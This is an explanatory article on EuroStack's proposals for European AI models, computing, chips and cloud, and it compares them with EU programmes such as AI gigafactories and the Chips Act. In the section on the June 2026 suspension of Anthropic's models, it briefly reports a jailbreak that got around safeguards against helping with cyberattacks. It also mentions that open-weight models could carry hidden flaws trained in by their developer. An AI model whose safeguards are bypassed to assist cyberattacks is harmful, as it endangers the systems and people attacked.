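# EuroStack's proposals for European AI models, compute and cloud

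## What is EuroStack, and why does it want European AI infrastructure?

EuroStack is a campaign for Europe to build, run and buy more of its own digital technology, from computer chips to artificial intelligence (AI). It took shape at a conference in the European Parliament in September 2024, and the name now covers two overlapping efforts. One is a research report, *EuroStack* by Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025), which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung published in February 2025. The other is the EuroStack Initiative, an industry-backed campaign associated with the economist Cristina Caffarra. Both object that Europe's companies and public services run largely on technology that American firms own. They differ on how much weight to give AI and who should lead the work.

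### How the stack works

A hospital that wants an AI assistant to summarise patient records needs a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The model needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. If the hospital does not own enough compute, it rents some through the cloud, which is storage, processing and software that a provider supplies over the internet from its own machines. The provider is likely to be a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Its machines sit in a data centre and need specialised chips and a steady supply of energy.

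The hospital may sign a single contract, but a supplier at any of these layers can raise its price or cut access. A developer can withdraw a model. A cloud company can charge more because the hospital would have to move its records and rebuild its software to leave. Chip shortages can limit the data centre's capacity, and higher electricity prices can raise the hospital's bill. Replacing one supplier solves only part of the problem, since a European model on an American cloud still stops if the cloud company switches it off. EuroStack uses the word "stack" because it sees digital technology as layers, each depending on those below it.

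Bria and colleagues identify seven layers and propose seven components, which are programmes for common European infrastructure. The table pairs the layers and components by subject, with the four components most directly relevant to AI models, computing and cloud in bold.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it includes | Proposed component |
|---|---|---|
| Critical resources | Raw materials, energy, water, skilled labour | None |
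| Chips | Processors and memory | **EuroChips**: European chip design and production |
| Networks | Fibre, cell towers, undersea cables | EuroConnect |
| Connected devices | Phones, laptops, sensors | SmartEurope IoT |
| Cloud | Data storage and computing power | **SovereignCloud**: cloud and AI data centres under European jurisdiction |
| Software | Operating systems and applications | EuroOS, including a digital identity wallet and the digital euro |
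| Data and AI | Data and the models that process it | **DataCommons**: shared industrial and public-interest data; **SovereignAI**: AI models and services |

The two sets do not match one to one. Data and AI have two components, while critical resources have none of their own, even though every data centre needs energy.

EuroStack's purpose is digital sovereignty, which means having the capabilities, capacity and control that Europe needs to make its own decisions about digital technology. The definition sets no threshold, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether a particular cloud or model meets it.

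### From an essay on AI to an industry foundation

Francesca Bria, the report's first author, is an innovation economist and a former chief technology officer of Barcelona. Bria and her co-authors trace the name EuroStack to an essay on "open, sovereign, independent AI" that she published on Medium, a blogging site, on 10 December 2023. In *Towards Sovereign AI*, published ten days earlier, Bria (2023) imagined a future in which AI agents mediate all digital interactions. She argued that such systems should therefore be open digital commons, meaning shared resources under public supervision, and called for a €10 billion European fund to support open AI models, data spaces, digital identity and payments. That article does not use the word EuroStack, but the report shares its support for public infrastructure.

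The Initiative gives a different account, calling EuroStack "our original idea" on its home page, *Building Europe's digital future*. Its first "pitch paper", *European Strategic Sovereign Digital Infrastructures* (Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues, 2025), explains the word as shorthand for investment in European public digital infrastructure, and acknowledges a debt to India Stack. India Stack is a set of open-source tools for digital identity, payments and data exchange, on which Indian companies and public bodies have built further services. The paper calls for something wider that would also include physical infrastructure such as chips and data centres.

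Both accounts include the conference of 24 September 2024. According to EuroStack's *Who We Are*, Bria and Caffarra organised it with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, Alexandra Geese, a Member of the European Parliament, and Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser. *Euro Stack Conference notes (sept. 2024)* (2024) records Whittaker's warning of a "bait and switch" in which money that Europe intends for sovereign AI could end up with non-European corporations, because the AI would run on their clouds.

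Caffarra's group published its pitch paper on 10 January 2025, and the Bertelsmann report followed a month later. Despite later quarrels, several people worked on both. Caffarra and Zenner reviewed the report, and four contributors to the pitch paper (Robin Berjon, Vittorio Bertola, Francesco Bonfiglio and Sebastiano Toffaletti) also contributed to the report.

On 14 March 2025, a group of companies and associations, including Airbus, OVHcloud and Nextcloud, sent an open letter to the European Commission. In a second letter that May, EuroStack (2025) summarised the demands as "Buy European", "Sell European" and "Fund European". In October 2025, the campaign's leading members created the non-profit EuroStack Initiative Foundation, giving the campaign a legal form. According to EuroStack's *A foundation to BUILD*, the first board consisted of technology business leaders from firms such as Proton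 and Ecosia, with Caffarra as acting chair. By November 2026, the Initiative had more than 500 signatories.

### Where each strand places AI

In the report, Bria and colleagues call AI the "cornerstone" of their vision because they expect it to raise productivity across the economy. They expect this to narrow the gap with the United States that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, described in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. They want sovereign AI platforms and shared data to be part of a public digital infrastructure, with governance based on digital commons. EU institutions and member states would sit on a steering committee with industry, academia and civil society. Bria and colleagues put the total investment at €300 billion over ten years.

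Berjon and colleagues treat AI mainly as a danger, describing it as a "Trojan horse" for further dependence. They argue that hyperscalers persuade governments afraid of being left behind to host large AI data centres. These centres are then treated as "sovereign" because they are in Europe, even though the hyperscalers still own them and hold the "kill switch" that can turn the service off. Foreign AI companies that serve water and electricity utilities also gain access to data about critical infrastructure.

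EuroStack's contributors want public and private partners to develop a European large language model, a foundation model that works with text, and they want funding for smaller, local alternatives. But "AI engines" are only one of six items in the software part of the plan, which also covers browsers, app stores and advertising. The contributors stress that the project "is not about public ownership", although they do want public investment. They often use the phrase "public good" to mean infrastructure that serves the public while industry takes the lead.

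EuroStack's March letter, *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025), has still less on AI. The signatories list AI frameworks and models as one layer among several, next to applications and platforms, and give priority to basic needs such as hardware autonomy and sovereign cloud. Their only other request that touches AI is that cloud users be able to shield their most sensitive data from foreign laws. The first goal they list is demand, because they reason that industry will invest once it can expect customers. On its *Open Letter* web page, the EuroStack Initiative states that AI "is not our sole path" to closing the competitiveness gap.

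The two strands have since moved further apart. In *Organizing "Demand Pull", Not Just "Supply Push"*, Caffarra, Charrier and colleagues (2026) call the report's price tag "a distraction" because sceptics used it to portray EuroStack as an unaffordable plan to replace the hyperscalers. They would rather reorganise what European companies already spend, starting with groups of buyers that pool some of their orders. On 9 July 2026, EuroStack (2026) replied to a *Foreign Policy* article that criticised its AI ideas as unrealistic. The Initiative described AI as "a use case: cloud + software + data" and denied offering any blueprint for AI sovereignty. It conceded that Europe will not produce a challenger to the leading American language models, but accepted the idea of a shared model somewhere behind the frontier as insurance.

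EuroStack treats AI and cloud as one problem for a commercial reason. It argues that the top American models reach customers only through the hyperscalers' clouds, so a company that adopts them on a large scale tends to buy the surrounding services too, and then finds it harder to move to a European provider. This is a plausible account of how AI could undo progress elsewhere in the stack. It applies less well to models whose trained parameters anyone can download, since a European cloud can run those as well.

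Both strands hold that regulating American companies will not by itself create European ones. Both want to connect existing European assets, support open source and steer public purchasing towards European suppliers. The report proposes building a public framework around these measures, whereas the Initiative wants commercial products with paying customers and distrusts plans from academics and officials.

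### How dependent is Europe?

Bria and colleagues write that Europe imports over 80% of its digital technologies, citing Draghi's September 2024 report. "Imports" is a loose word here. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's later *Public AI Policy Brief*, non-EU companies provide about 80% of the digital products, services and infrastructure used in Europe. By that wording, the figure depends on the supplier's nationality, regardless of where its machines are. The brief also reports that 83% of the €264 billion Europe spends each year on cloud and software services, or roughly €219 billion, goes to American providers.

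According to the report, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold almost 70% of the European cloud infrastructure market, while the largest European provider holds just 2%. These figures come from a release on fourth-quarter cloud spending by the market analysts Synergy Research Group, accessed in January 2025. The newer Bertelsmann Stiftung figure for the three American companies is "more than 65%", which is too close to the older one to show whether their share has changed.

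Berjon and colleagues write that European cloud providers' share of the European market fell from 26% in 2017 to 10% at the start of 2025, and that the industry could disappear within three to five years if the decline continued. At the average rate of decline between those two figures, about two percentage points a year, the share would reach zero in closer to five years than three. But a linear projection is a weak forecast, and the providers' sales would not necessarily fall with their share if the market were growing.

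The figure for AI is the oldest. Bria and colleagues report that developers in the United States produced 70% of the foundation models released since 2017 and developers in China 15%, which leaves 15% for Europe and everyone else. The numbers come from a 2023 feasibility study by the German initiative LEAM, so they predate most of the models now in use. They also count every model equally, regardless of how many people use it. The Initiative's concession about frontier models in July 2026 is probably better evidence of Europe's position today.

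Europe and other regions depend on each other for chips. Europe consumes about 20% of the world's microchips and manufactures 9%, according to the same report, and it relies heavily on Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung for advanced ones. But the Dutch company ASML leads the world market for the lithography machines used to make advanced chips.

Market shares show how exposed Europe is, but not whether a supplier would ever use its position. Caffarra and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Lünendonk & Hossenfelder in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which 83% of companies considered a "kill switch" scenario realistic and only 57% had an exit strategy for changing providers. These answers measure worry, and perhaps a lack of preparation, rather than likelihood. Bria (2024) also points out a legal risk in *European Digital Independence*. The US CLOUD Act could compel access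 to data without European consent, which would matter to a hospital even if its service never went down.

Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. The order gives firmer support to EuroStack's general fear, but it is awkward for the Initiative because a European cloud would not have restored access to the models. A hospital that lost access would have needed another model.

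Neither strand proposes that Europe make everything itself. The EuroStack Initiative rejects "decoupling" from American technology and wants European alternatives alongside it. Bria and colleagues write that complete self-sufficiency is "neither feasible nor desirable", because no single region has all the resources and expertise the stack requires. They expect critical dependencies to remain even if their plan succeeds, and propose monitoring these dependencies and preparing for disruption.

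## What kind of AI models does EuroStack want Europe to build?

EuroStack's research report proposes a mix of AI models rather than one European rival to ChatGPT. Bria and colleagues call their plan SovereignAI. It includes large multilingual models, smaller models for particular sectors and regions, and applications that may also use models from outside Europe. The EuroStack Initiative offers no such plan.

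### What SovereignAI would include

Existing European projects would build the large models on public supercomputers. Bria and colleagues name three: the EU's AI Factories, which offer computing time and support; OpenGPT-X, a German research project on language models; and the German initiative LEAM. They recommend "specialized large-scale models", which are not quite general-purpose, to cover Europe's languages and cultures and the needs of particular fields. Smaller models would serve niche sectors and individual regions.

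EuroStack wants the models to be open source "where feasible", but does not define what counts as feasible. It would also let applications combine European technology with "globally available models" to speed up deployment. Under this plan, a hospital could use a European application that summarises patient records with an American model. The hospital would have the application sooner, but the American developer could still withdraw the model.

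The report illustrates its proposals with fictional people who use AI for industrial and scientific work that doesn't require the world's best chatbot. Markus, a car manufacturer in Munich, uses AI that analyses data from factories across the EU to cut waste and energy use. Maria, who manages a biotech product in Ljubljana, runs simulations on supercomputers in Italy and Finland while AI looks for genetic markers in data that stay where they are stored.

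### Which targets does the report set?

Bria and colleagues attach numbers to money, companies and energy, but not to the models themselves.

| Subject | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federated AI platforms | €1 billion for partnerships to manage them | None |
| AI companies | 500 start-ups, scale-ups and small firms | 2030 |
| Open-source software | Compulsory "where necessary" in public services and critical infrastructure | 2026 |
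| Energy | 30% less use across the whole stack | 2030 |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | €10 billion at first, €300 billion in total | Ten years |

The recommendations do not set the number of models Europe should train, their size, a budget for each or a date for the first. Sovereign AI models are one of the fund's priorities, but no share of the money is set aside for them. Work on sovereign AI would begin in the first year, with an evaluation in the third, but the evaluators would have little to measure a model against without a performance target. Bria and colleagues accept that a later version of the plan must assign actors, resources and timelines.

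The target for companies is also inconsistent. In one passage it is to create 500 AI firms by 2030, and in another it is to help 500 "AI and quantum startups" grow, which the EU could do without anyone founding a new company.

The recommendations cover access and ownership in more detail. A "European AI for All" programme would publish pre-trained open-source models for European languages and industries, and give small firms vouchers for advice and cloud computing. The European Investment Bank and the European Innovation Council, which funds young technology companies, would buy stakes in promising AI firms to prevent foreign takeovers.

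### Training on data that stays put

Models need data as well as computing power, and Bria and colleagues expect data to become harder to get. Websites such as Reddit now restrict access to material that developers once collected freely, while Elon Musk's xAI can train on posts from his social network, X. Europe has few platforms of that size, but it has a lot of industrial data.

DataCommons, the report's component for shared data, would draw on that strength. Its industrial half would build on platforms such as Catena-X, through which carmakers and their suppliers exchange data. In the other half, "Data Trusts" would manage data of public interest, such as data on health or city planning, as a common resource. Public contracts would require suppliers to share data and state how they use it to train AI. Bria and colleagues also suggest studying whether European innovators should get preferential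 access.

A carmaker may not want to give its production records to a rival, and a hospital is often not allowed to share its patients' records at all. To train models on such data, the report proposes "composite learning", a hybrid of three methods. Distributed learning splits a training job among many machines. Decentralised learning has no single controlling centre. Federated learning leaves the data with their owners and sends the model to them instead.

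Suppose three factories want a model that predicts when a machine will fail. For simplicity, the model has a single parameter, the weight given to vibration. A coordinator sends each factory the same starting value, 0.50. Each factory adjusts the value using its own records and sends back only the result. The coordinator averages the results in proportion to each factory's number of records.

| Factory | Records | Share of records | Parameter after local training | Share × parameter |
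|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1.0** | | **0.56** |

The new shared value is 0.56, and the next round starts from there. A real system does this for every parameter over many rounds. Factory A ends up with a model trained on ten times as many records as it owns, and no factory has shared its records.

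The protection is limited because the parameters depend on the records, and an attacker can sometimes use the parameters to reconstruct parts of the training data. Careful operators therefore add encryption or random noise. Bria and colleagues overstate this protection when they write that federated models ensure compliance with the EU's data protection law, since the method reduces only one of the risks that the operator has to deal with.

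Federated learning also does not replace a supercomputer. In the basic version, every participant trains a full copy of the model. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Each factory would need at least twenty AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold the training job. At two bytes per parameter, it would also have to upload 200 gigabytes after every round. The model would still not learn French or tax law from three factories' vibration records.

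Federated learning therefore suits training narrow models or adapting a general model that is already trained. The report's own plan for an open AI marketplace seems to reflect this limit, since it would use federated models but train them on the EuroHPC supercomputers.

### How good is the evidence that Europe can do it?

Bria and colleagues wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with R1, a cheap and capable model. They report that DeepSeek trained R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips over 55 days for around $5.6 million, compared with an estimated $100 million for GPT-4. They treat this as a sign that the cost barrier can fall.

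The $5.6 million is the rental price of computing time for one training run. Two thousand chips running for 55 days come to 2.64 million chip-hours, at about $2.10 an hour. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 on V3, the base model from which the company later made R1. The report expressly excludes earlier research and experiments, and the sum also omits salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips. The $100 million for GPT-4 comes from a blog post of ChatGPT statistics, so both figures in the comparison are weak. DeepSeek did show that a good training run can be cheap for a team that already has the chips and knows how to use them, but Europe would still have to pay for the team, the chips and the failed attempts.

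The European examples are mixed. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that grew out of research at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, shows that European academics can start something widely used. Mistral, in Paris, publishes open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. But Bria and colleagues say that a partnership with Microsoft secures Mistral's ability to train them. In return, Microsoft gets exclusive access to some of the models. They add that Mistral reduces its dependence on non-European platforms by also using CoreWeave and Scaleway, although CoreWeave is American. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML has since become a large shareholder in Mistral, investing €1.3 billion in September 2025. Mistral has also begun to build its own computing service, using Nvidia chips.

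Bria and colleagues describe the German company Aleph Alpha as a "notable exception" to reliance on American technology giants. Its partners for sovereign AI, the chip designer Cerebras and the server maker HPE, are not among those giants, but they are American, so the US government can restrict their exports just as it can restrict Nvidia's. A more serious problem for SovereignAI is that, according to the report itself, Aleph Alpha had already shifted from developing its own language models to helping customers use existing ones.

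OpenGPT-X released Teuken-7B, a model that covers all 24 official EU languages, in November 2024. It has 7 billion parameters, compared with the 175 billion that the report gives for ChatGPT-3.5. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, and a small model can serve a hospital or a town hall well. Still, the project is better evidence that Europe can build the multilingual models SovereignAI calls for than that it can build large ones.

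In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest open-weight models come from China. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) calls Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. This somewhat overstates their performance, since the best of them are still some months behind the American models, but European developers trail both the Americans and the Chinese.

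### When "open" is not open enough

SovereignAI relies heavily on open source, but Bria and colleagues warn that large firms can use "open" AI to strengthen their own position. A company publishes research, tools or a model, outside developers improve them for free, and the company uses the improvements in closed products. Meta's Llama models attract developers to Meta's technology in this way. The open-source programming frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch also steer developers towards the platforms of Google and Meta.

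The label "open source" also covers models with very different degrees of openness. Bria and colleagues apply it to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek released the trained parameters and not the training data. A European user can run and adapt such a model without asking permission, but cannot check what data it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

The proposed marketplace sets a stricter standard, under which models would be trained on public-domain works and data whose owners have waived their rights. Anyone could then inspect and reuse the training material, and copyright disputes would be rarer. The models would probably be less capable, because this material is a small part of what the leading developers use, and much of it is old.

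### The Commission moves towards industry

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would support a research initiative run jointly with the member states. The initiative would cover frontier AI (the most capable general models), physical AI (which controls robots and other machines) and industrial AI. It is broader than SovereignAI because it includes frontier models, which Bria and colleagues do not ask for. The Commission also presents open source as a route to technological sovereignty.

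By autumn the Commission's emphasis had changed. It had announced AI gigafactories in February 2025 so that Europe could develop frontier models, according to *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org. Since then Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, has advised Europe to put less effort into competing with the United States and China on such models and more into using AI in its own industry. On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, and pointed to the high-quality data from which European companies could make customised industrial models.

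Stroebele Romero calls this a change of course, but so far only the rhetoric has changed. The call for gigafactories is still running, the proposed law still includes frontier AI, and von der Leyen also said that Europe needs its own computing capacity to protect national security. If the change lasts, the Commission will have moved closer to both strands of EuroStack: the report's position on specialised models and industrial data, and the Initiative's view of AI as something for companies to use. The large multilingual models would then have the weakest political support of anything in SovereignAI.

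### What happened when the US government cut off two models

The Commission's new emphasis assumes that European companies will be able to get good models from someone else. That assumption came into doubt on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an export control directive that day ordering the company to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national.

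The order covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it was wider than the restriction on users outside the United States that Tech Policy Press described. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers but kept its other models available. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the directive.

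The government's reasons are less certain. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, and the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and disagreed with the order.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reproduces the notice. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The interruption lasted 19 days from shutdown to the start of restoration.

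Reiners considers the resulting fear of a "kill switch" overblown, arguing that the White House reacted hastily to a security worry with the only tool it had, and that a government trying to coerce its allies would find less self-destructive ways than shutting off its most profitable companies. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Europe was the target. But a European customer loses the model whatever the motive, and the episode showed that a single letter is enough to cut off access within hours.

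The EU has since failed to get a promise that this will not happen again. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal assurance.

### Build a frontier model or adapt an open one?

That refusal gives supporters of a European frontier model a strong argument. If the best models become essential for defence, research or cybersecurity, a buyer without guaranteed access could be cut off, and an older model may not be an adequate substitute. Open-weight models only partly solve this problem, because their developers can stop publishing new ones. Training a model also keeps skills in Europe that adapting one does not. Europe might be able to share the cost, as Reiners notes that the EU and Canada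 are looking to work together on alternatives to American AI.

The main objection to competing with the United States on frontier models is cost. Investors put $2.4 billion into generative AI in Europe in 2023, compared with $22.4 billion in the United States, according to the report. Bria and colleagues write that matching the largest American spending would "neither be sustainable nor strategically prudent" for the EU. Frontier models also become outdated quickly, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones.

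Adapting an open-weight model costs far less and directly addresses what happened in June. Once a hospital has downloaded the parameters and runs them on its own machines or a European cloud, no foreign government can switch that copy off. However, the best candidates are Chinese, and Reiners points out that Europe has grown more wary of Chinese technology. A hospital can keep patient data away from the developer by running the model itself, but it cannot easily find a bias or a hidden flaw that the developer trained into it.

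The June episode supports a middle course. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models, and a hospital summarising patient records could probably have managed with one of those. If the order had covered every American model, the hospital would have needed a substitute that was good enough, already tested and running on computers it could rely on. The Initiative accepted in July that a European model some way behind the frontier could serve as that substitute. A carefully checked open-weight model could too. Neither would help a user who needs the very best model, such as a security team facing attackers who have it.

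## How do its compute and chip plans compare with the EU's?

A European substitute for an American model needs computers to train and run it. EuroStack's research report proposes building this capacity around Europe's public supercomputers, with mid-sized data centres alongside them. The European Commission also starts from the supercomputers, but is seeking investors for seven much larger data centres. Under either plan, most of the AI chips would probably come from Nvidia for years.

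### A public alternative built on EuroHPC

EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers. Bria and colleagues count it as a success because Europe had none of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2016 and three by November 2024. They want to expand it into "a public alternative for computing power", so developers can train models outside the hyperscalers' clouds.

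The supercomputers would need some adapting, because they were developed for scientific simulation, which needs very precise arithmetic and lets users wait in a queue. Training an AI model tolerates less precise arithmetic but can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A hospital that uses a trained model to summarise patient records needs answers within seconds, day and night. Bria and colleagues would add AI Factories, mid-sized data centres and a "sovereign AI cloud", which could handle this everyday use.

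EuroStack also proposes running the network on clean energy, citing Finland's LUMI supercomputer, which uses only hydropower. Data centres consumed 2.7% of Europe's electricity in 2022 and almost 20% of Ireland's, and cooling can take up to 40% of a centre's energy. The proposals would also require AI companies to publish their energy use and emissions, from making the hardware to running the models.

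EuroStack would put EuroHPC, the EU's quantum research programme and similar projects under a single governance framework. An independent body modelled on the European Central Bank would oversee it, and a consortium of member states would coordinate national contributions. Bria and colleagues promise less bureaucracy, but governments that now help decide how EuroHPC spends their money would have to give some of that control to a new institution.

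The recommendations set no numerical target for AI chips or computing capacity. Bria and colleagues acknowledge that AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete, so a public network would need steady investment rather than one large purchase.

### What is the EU building?

The Commission's AI Factories and gigafactories are computing centres, InvestAI is its drive to raise money, and the AI Continent Action Plan is the strategy that connects them.

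| Programme | What it does | Who pays | Who gets access | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | Offer computing time, data and support around EuroHPC supercomputers | The EU and participating states | Researchers, public bodies and companies; start-ups and small firms can apply for free time | 19 centres, from Finland to Spain |
| AI gigafactories | Would train and run the largest models, with at least 100,000 AI chips each | One third public money, two thirds private | European companies, probably mostly as paying customers | All seven are still plans |
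| InvestAI | Aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI | Mostly private investors | Offers no computing time itself | The gigafactory call is its main computing project |
| AI Continent Action Plan | Sets goals for computing, data, adoption, skills and simpler rules | Relies on other programmes' budgets | Offers no computing time itself | The cloud and AI law it announced is still a proposal |

Bria and colleagues put the investment in AI Factories at €750 million. The Commission's much broader figure of €10 billion covers EU and national spending on AI Factories and supercomputers from 2021 to 2027.

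The call for gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. EuroHPC's amended rules let the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment if the participating states pay at least as much. Together these shares make up the public third of the funding. But only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

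Von der Leyen repeated the plan in mid-November, when she spoke of mobilising about €30 billion for seven gigafactories. The figure appears in Sputnik's *欧盟委员会主席：计划斥资300亿欧元在欧洲建设七座人工智能超级工厂* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency. The figure matches the total in the July call, so it is probably the same money.

The plan has grown since early 2025, when the Commission first proposed up to five gigafactories and a €20 billion fund. The average budget per site has barely changed, rising from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion. With 100,000 chips at each site, €30 billion comes to roughly €43,000 per chip, which must also cover the building, the network and the power supply. A leading Nvidia chip alone can cost €30,000 or more, so bidders may have to start with fewer chips or find more money.

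Electricity is a smaller part of the cost than one would expect from the debate. Power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a gigafactory would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. That would cost roughly €120 million at €100 per megawatt-hour. Halving the price would save €60 million a year on a site that cost €4.3 billion to build.

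### How long would it take to train a model?

The time a training run takes is its total number of operations divided by the number the machine completes each second. That rate depends on the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed the training software can use. The table compares a gigafactory with two EuroHPC supercomputers, Leonardo in Italy and the newer JUPITER in Germany, for a run of 10^26 operations.

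| | Gigafactory | JUPITER | Leonardo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 100,000 | About 24,000 | About 13,800 |
| Operations per second per chip | 10^15 | 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^14 |
| Share of speed used | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Useful operations per second | 4 × 10^19 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Time for 10^26 operations | 29 days | 4 months | 22 months |

The inputs are reasonable but rough. A speed of 10^15 operations a second is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, at the precision commonly used for training. Newer chips are more than twice as fast, so a gigafactory equipped with them could finish in about two weeks. Leonardo uses a customised version of Nvidia's older A100 that is somewhat faster than the standard one, so it would finish a little sooner. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, so 40% is realistic for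 a skilled team.

A training run of this size is enough for a very good model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. JUPITER could complete a comparable run in about four months if no one else used the machine.

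However, the figure leaves out earlier experiments, where a developer may test many designs and abandon most of them. It also leaves out the computing needed to serve users, which continues for as long as people use the model. The case for gigafactories depends more on this additional computing than on the final training run.

McNeil also reports that a gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU, and that seven of them would more than double current capacity. At that ratio, seven gigafactories would add the equivalent of 28 centres to the existing 19, raising capacity to about two and a half times today's level. But this assumes that the existing centres have about 25,000 modern chips each. Leonardo has little more than half that number, and its chips are older, so the real increase would probably be larger.

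### Why would the chips still come from Nvidia?

Bria and colleagues report that Nvidia controls more than 80% of the market for specialised AI chips. Its position depends partly on CUDA, the software platform developers use to program its chips. CUDA works only with Nvidia's hardware, and developers have spent years writing AI software that relies on it. A rival must therefore offer a fast chip and persuade developers to adapt and retest their programs.

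EuroChips, the report's semiconductor component, would support several European alternatives. One is RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor executes. Anyone can design a RISC-V chip without paying for a licence, whereas Arm, which belongs to Japan's SoftBank, charges for its technology. Bria and colleagues want to fund RISC-V chips and the software those chips need.

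RISC-V is a free instruction standard, which removes one cost, but a company still has to design a competitive chip and find a factory to make it. The report cites a forecast that the RISC-V market will reach €2.6 billion by 2027. It gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue for a single quarter of 2024 as €26.3 billion, about ten times as much.

The French company SiPearl is designing a processor called Rhea. It uses Arm designs, although Bria and colleagues present it as part of a move away from proprietary technologies such as Arm's. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures it. Rhea is a general-purpose processor, which can work beside AI chips but cannot replace them. The designers of the JUPITER supercomputer chose Rhea for one part of the machine and Nvidia chips for the part that does most of the AI work.

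Photonic chips use light instead of electrical signals, which could make them faster and reduce their energy use. Spain's Institute of Photonic Sciences leads a €380 million European project to develop them. The project may help Europe with later hardware, but a gigafactory needs chips that manufacturers can already deliver in the tens of thousands.

Europe's strongest position is in chipmaking machines. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. But Europe has little capacity to make these chips itself, and US export controls limit where ASML can sell its machines. Using ASML as a bargaining tool would also be risky, because withholding machines from TSMC would threaten Europe's own supply of AI chips.

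Bria and colleagues suggest that public buyers pool their purchasing power and favour AI chips from open-source projects over Nvidia's. No such chip can yet match Nvidia's for large-scale training. A more achievable first step would be to require that publicly funded software run on chips from several makers. Buyers jointly ordering 700,000 chips for seven gigafactories might be able to insist on this, although the main alternatives to Nvidia are also American.

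### Can Europe reach 20% of world chip production?

The EU's Chips Act, backed by a €43 billion investment plan, aims to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Bria and colleagues put Europe's current share at about 10% and expect the world market to grow from €600 billion in 2024 to €1 trillion in 2030, so doubling the share would require European production to more than triple, from about €60 billion to €200 billion.

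The EU is unlikely to meet its 2030 target for global chip market share. The European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the Commission's own forecast for that year was 11.7%. It also found that the Commission controls only about 5% of the Chips Act's expected funding, with the rest coming from member states and industry. Bria and colleagues describe Intel's planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg as delayed, but Intel cancelled it in July 2025.

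Bria and colleagues keep the 20% goal but recommend focusing on valuable niches, such as energy-efficient AI chips. They criticise the Chips Act for its weak links to the industries that buy chips and propose partnerships between chipmakers and their customers. Carmakers are an obvious starting point because they account for 37% of European chip consumption. The EU would also screen foreign investment more strictly so that start-ups designing AI and quantum chips stay European-owned.

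EuroStack's most demanding proposal is that half of the processors and AI chips in critical infrastructure, defence and public administration should be "European-made" by 2030. It does not specify whether a chip designed in Europe but manufactured in Taiwan, such as one of SiPearl's, would count. If so, SiPearl could help meet the target, but Europe would still depend on TSMC. Otherwise, Europe would need to build advanced chip factories within four years.

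EuroStack's industry supporters want capital as well as customers. Their letter of March 2025, whose signatories include SiPearl, called for a Sovereign Infrastructure Fund to support expensive technologies such as chips and quantum computing. By contrast, Le Maistre (2026), in *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty ‘package’*, found no sign of capital commitments in the Commission's technology sovereignty package of June 2026.

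### How do the budgets compare?

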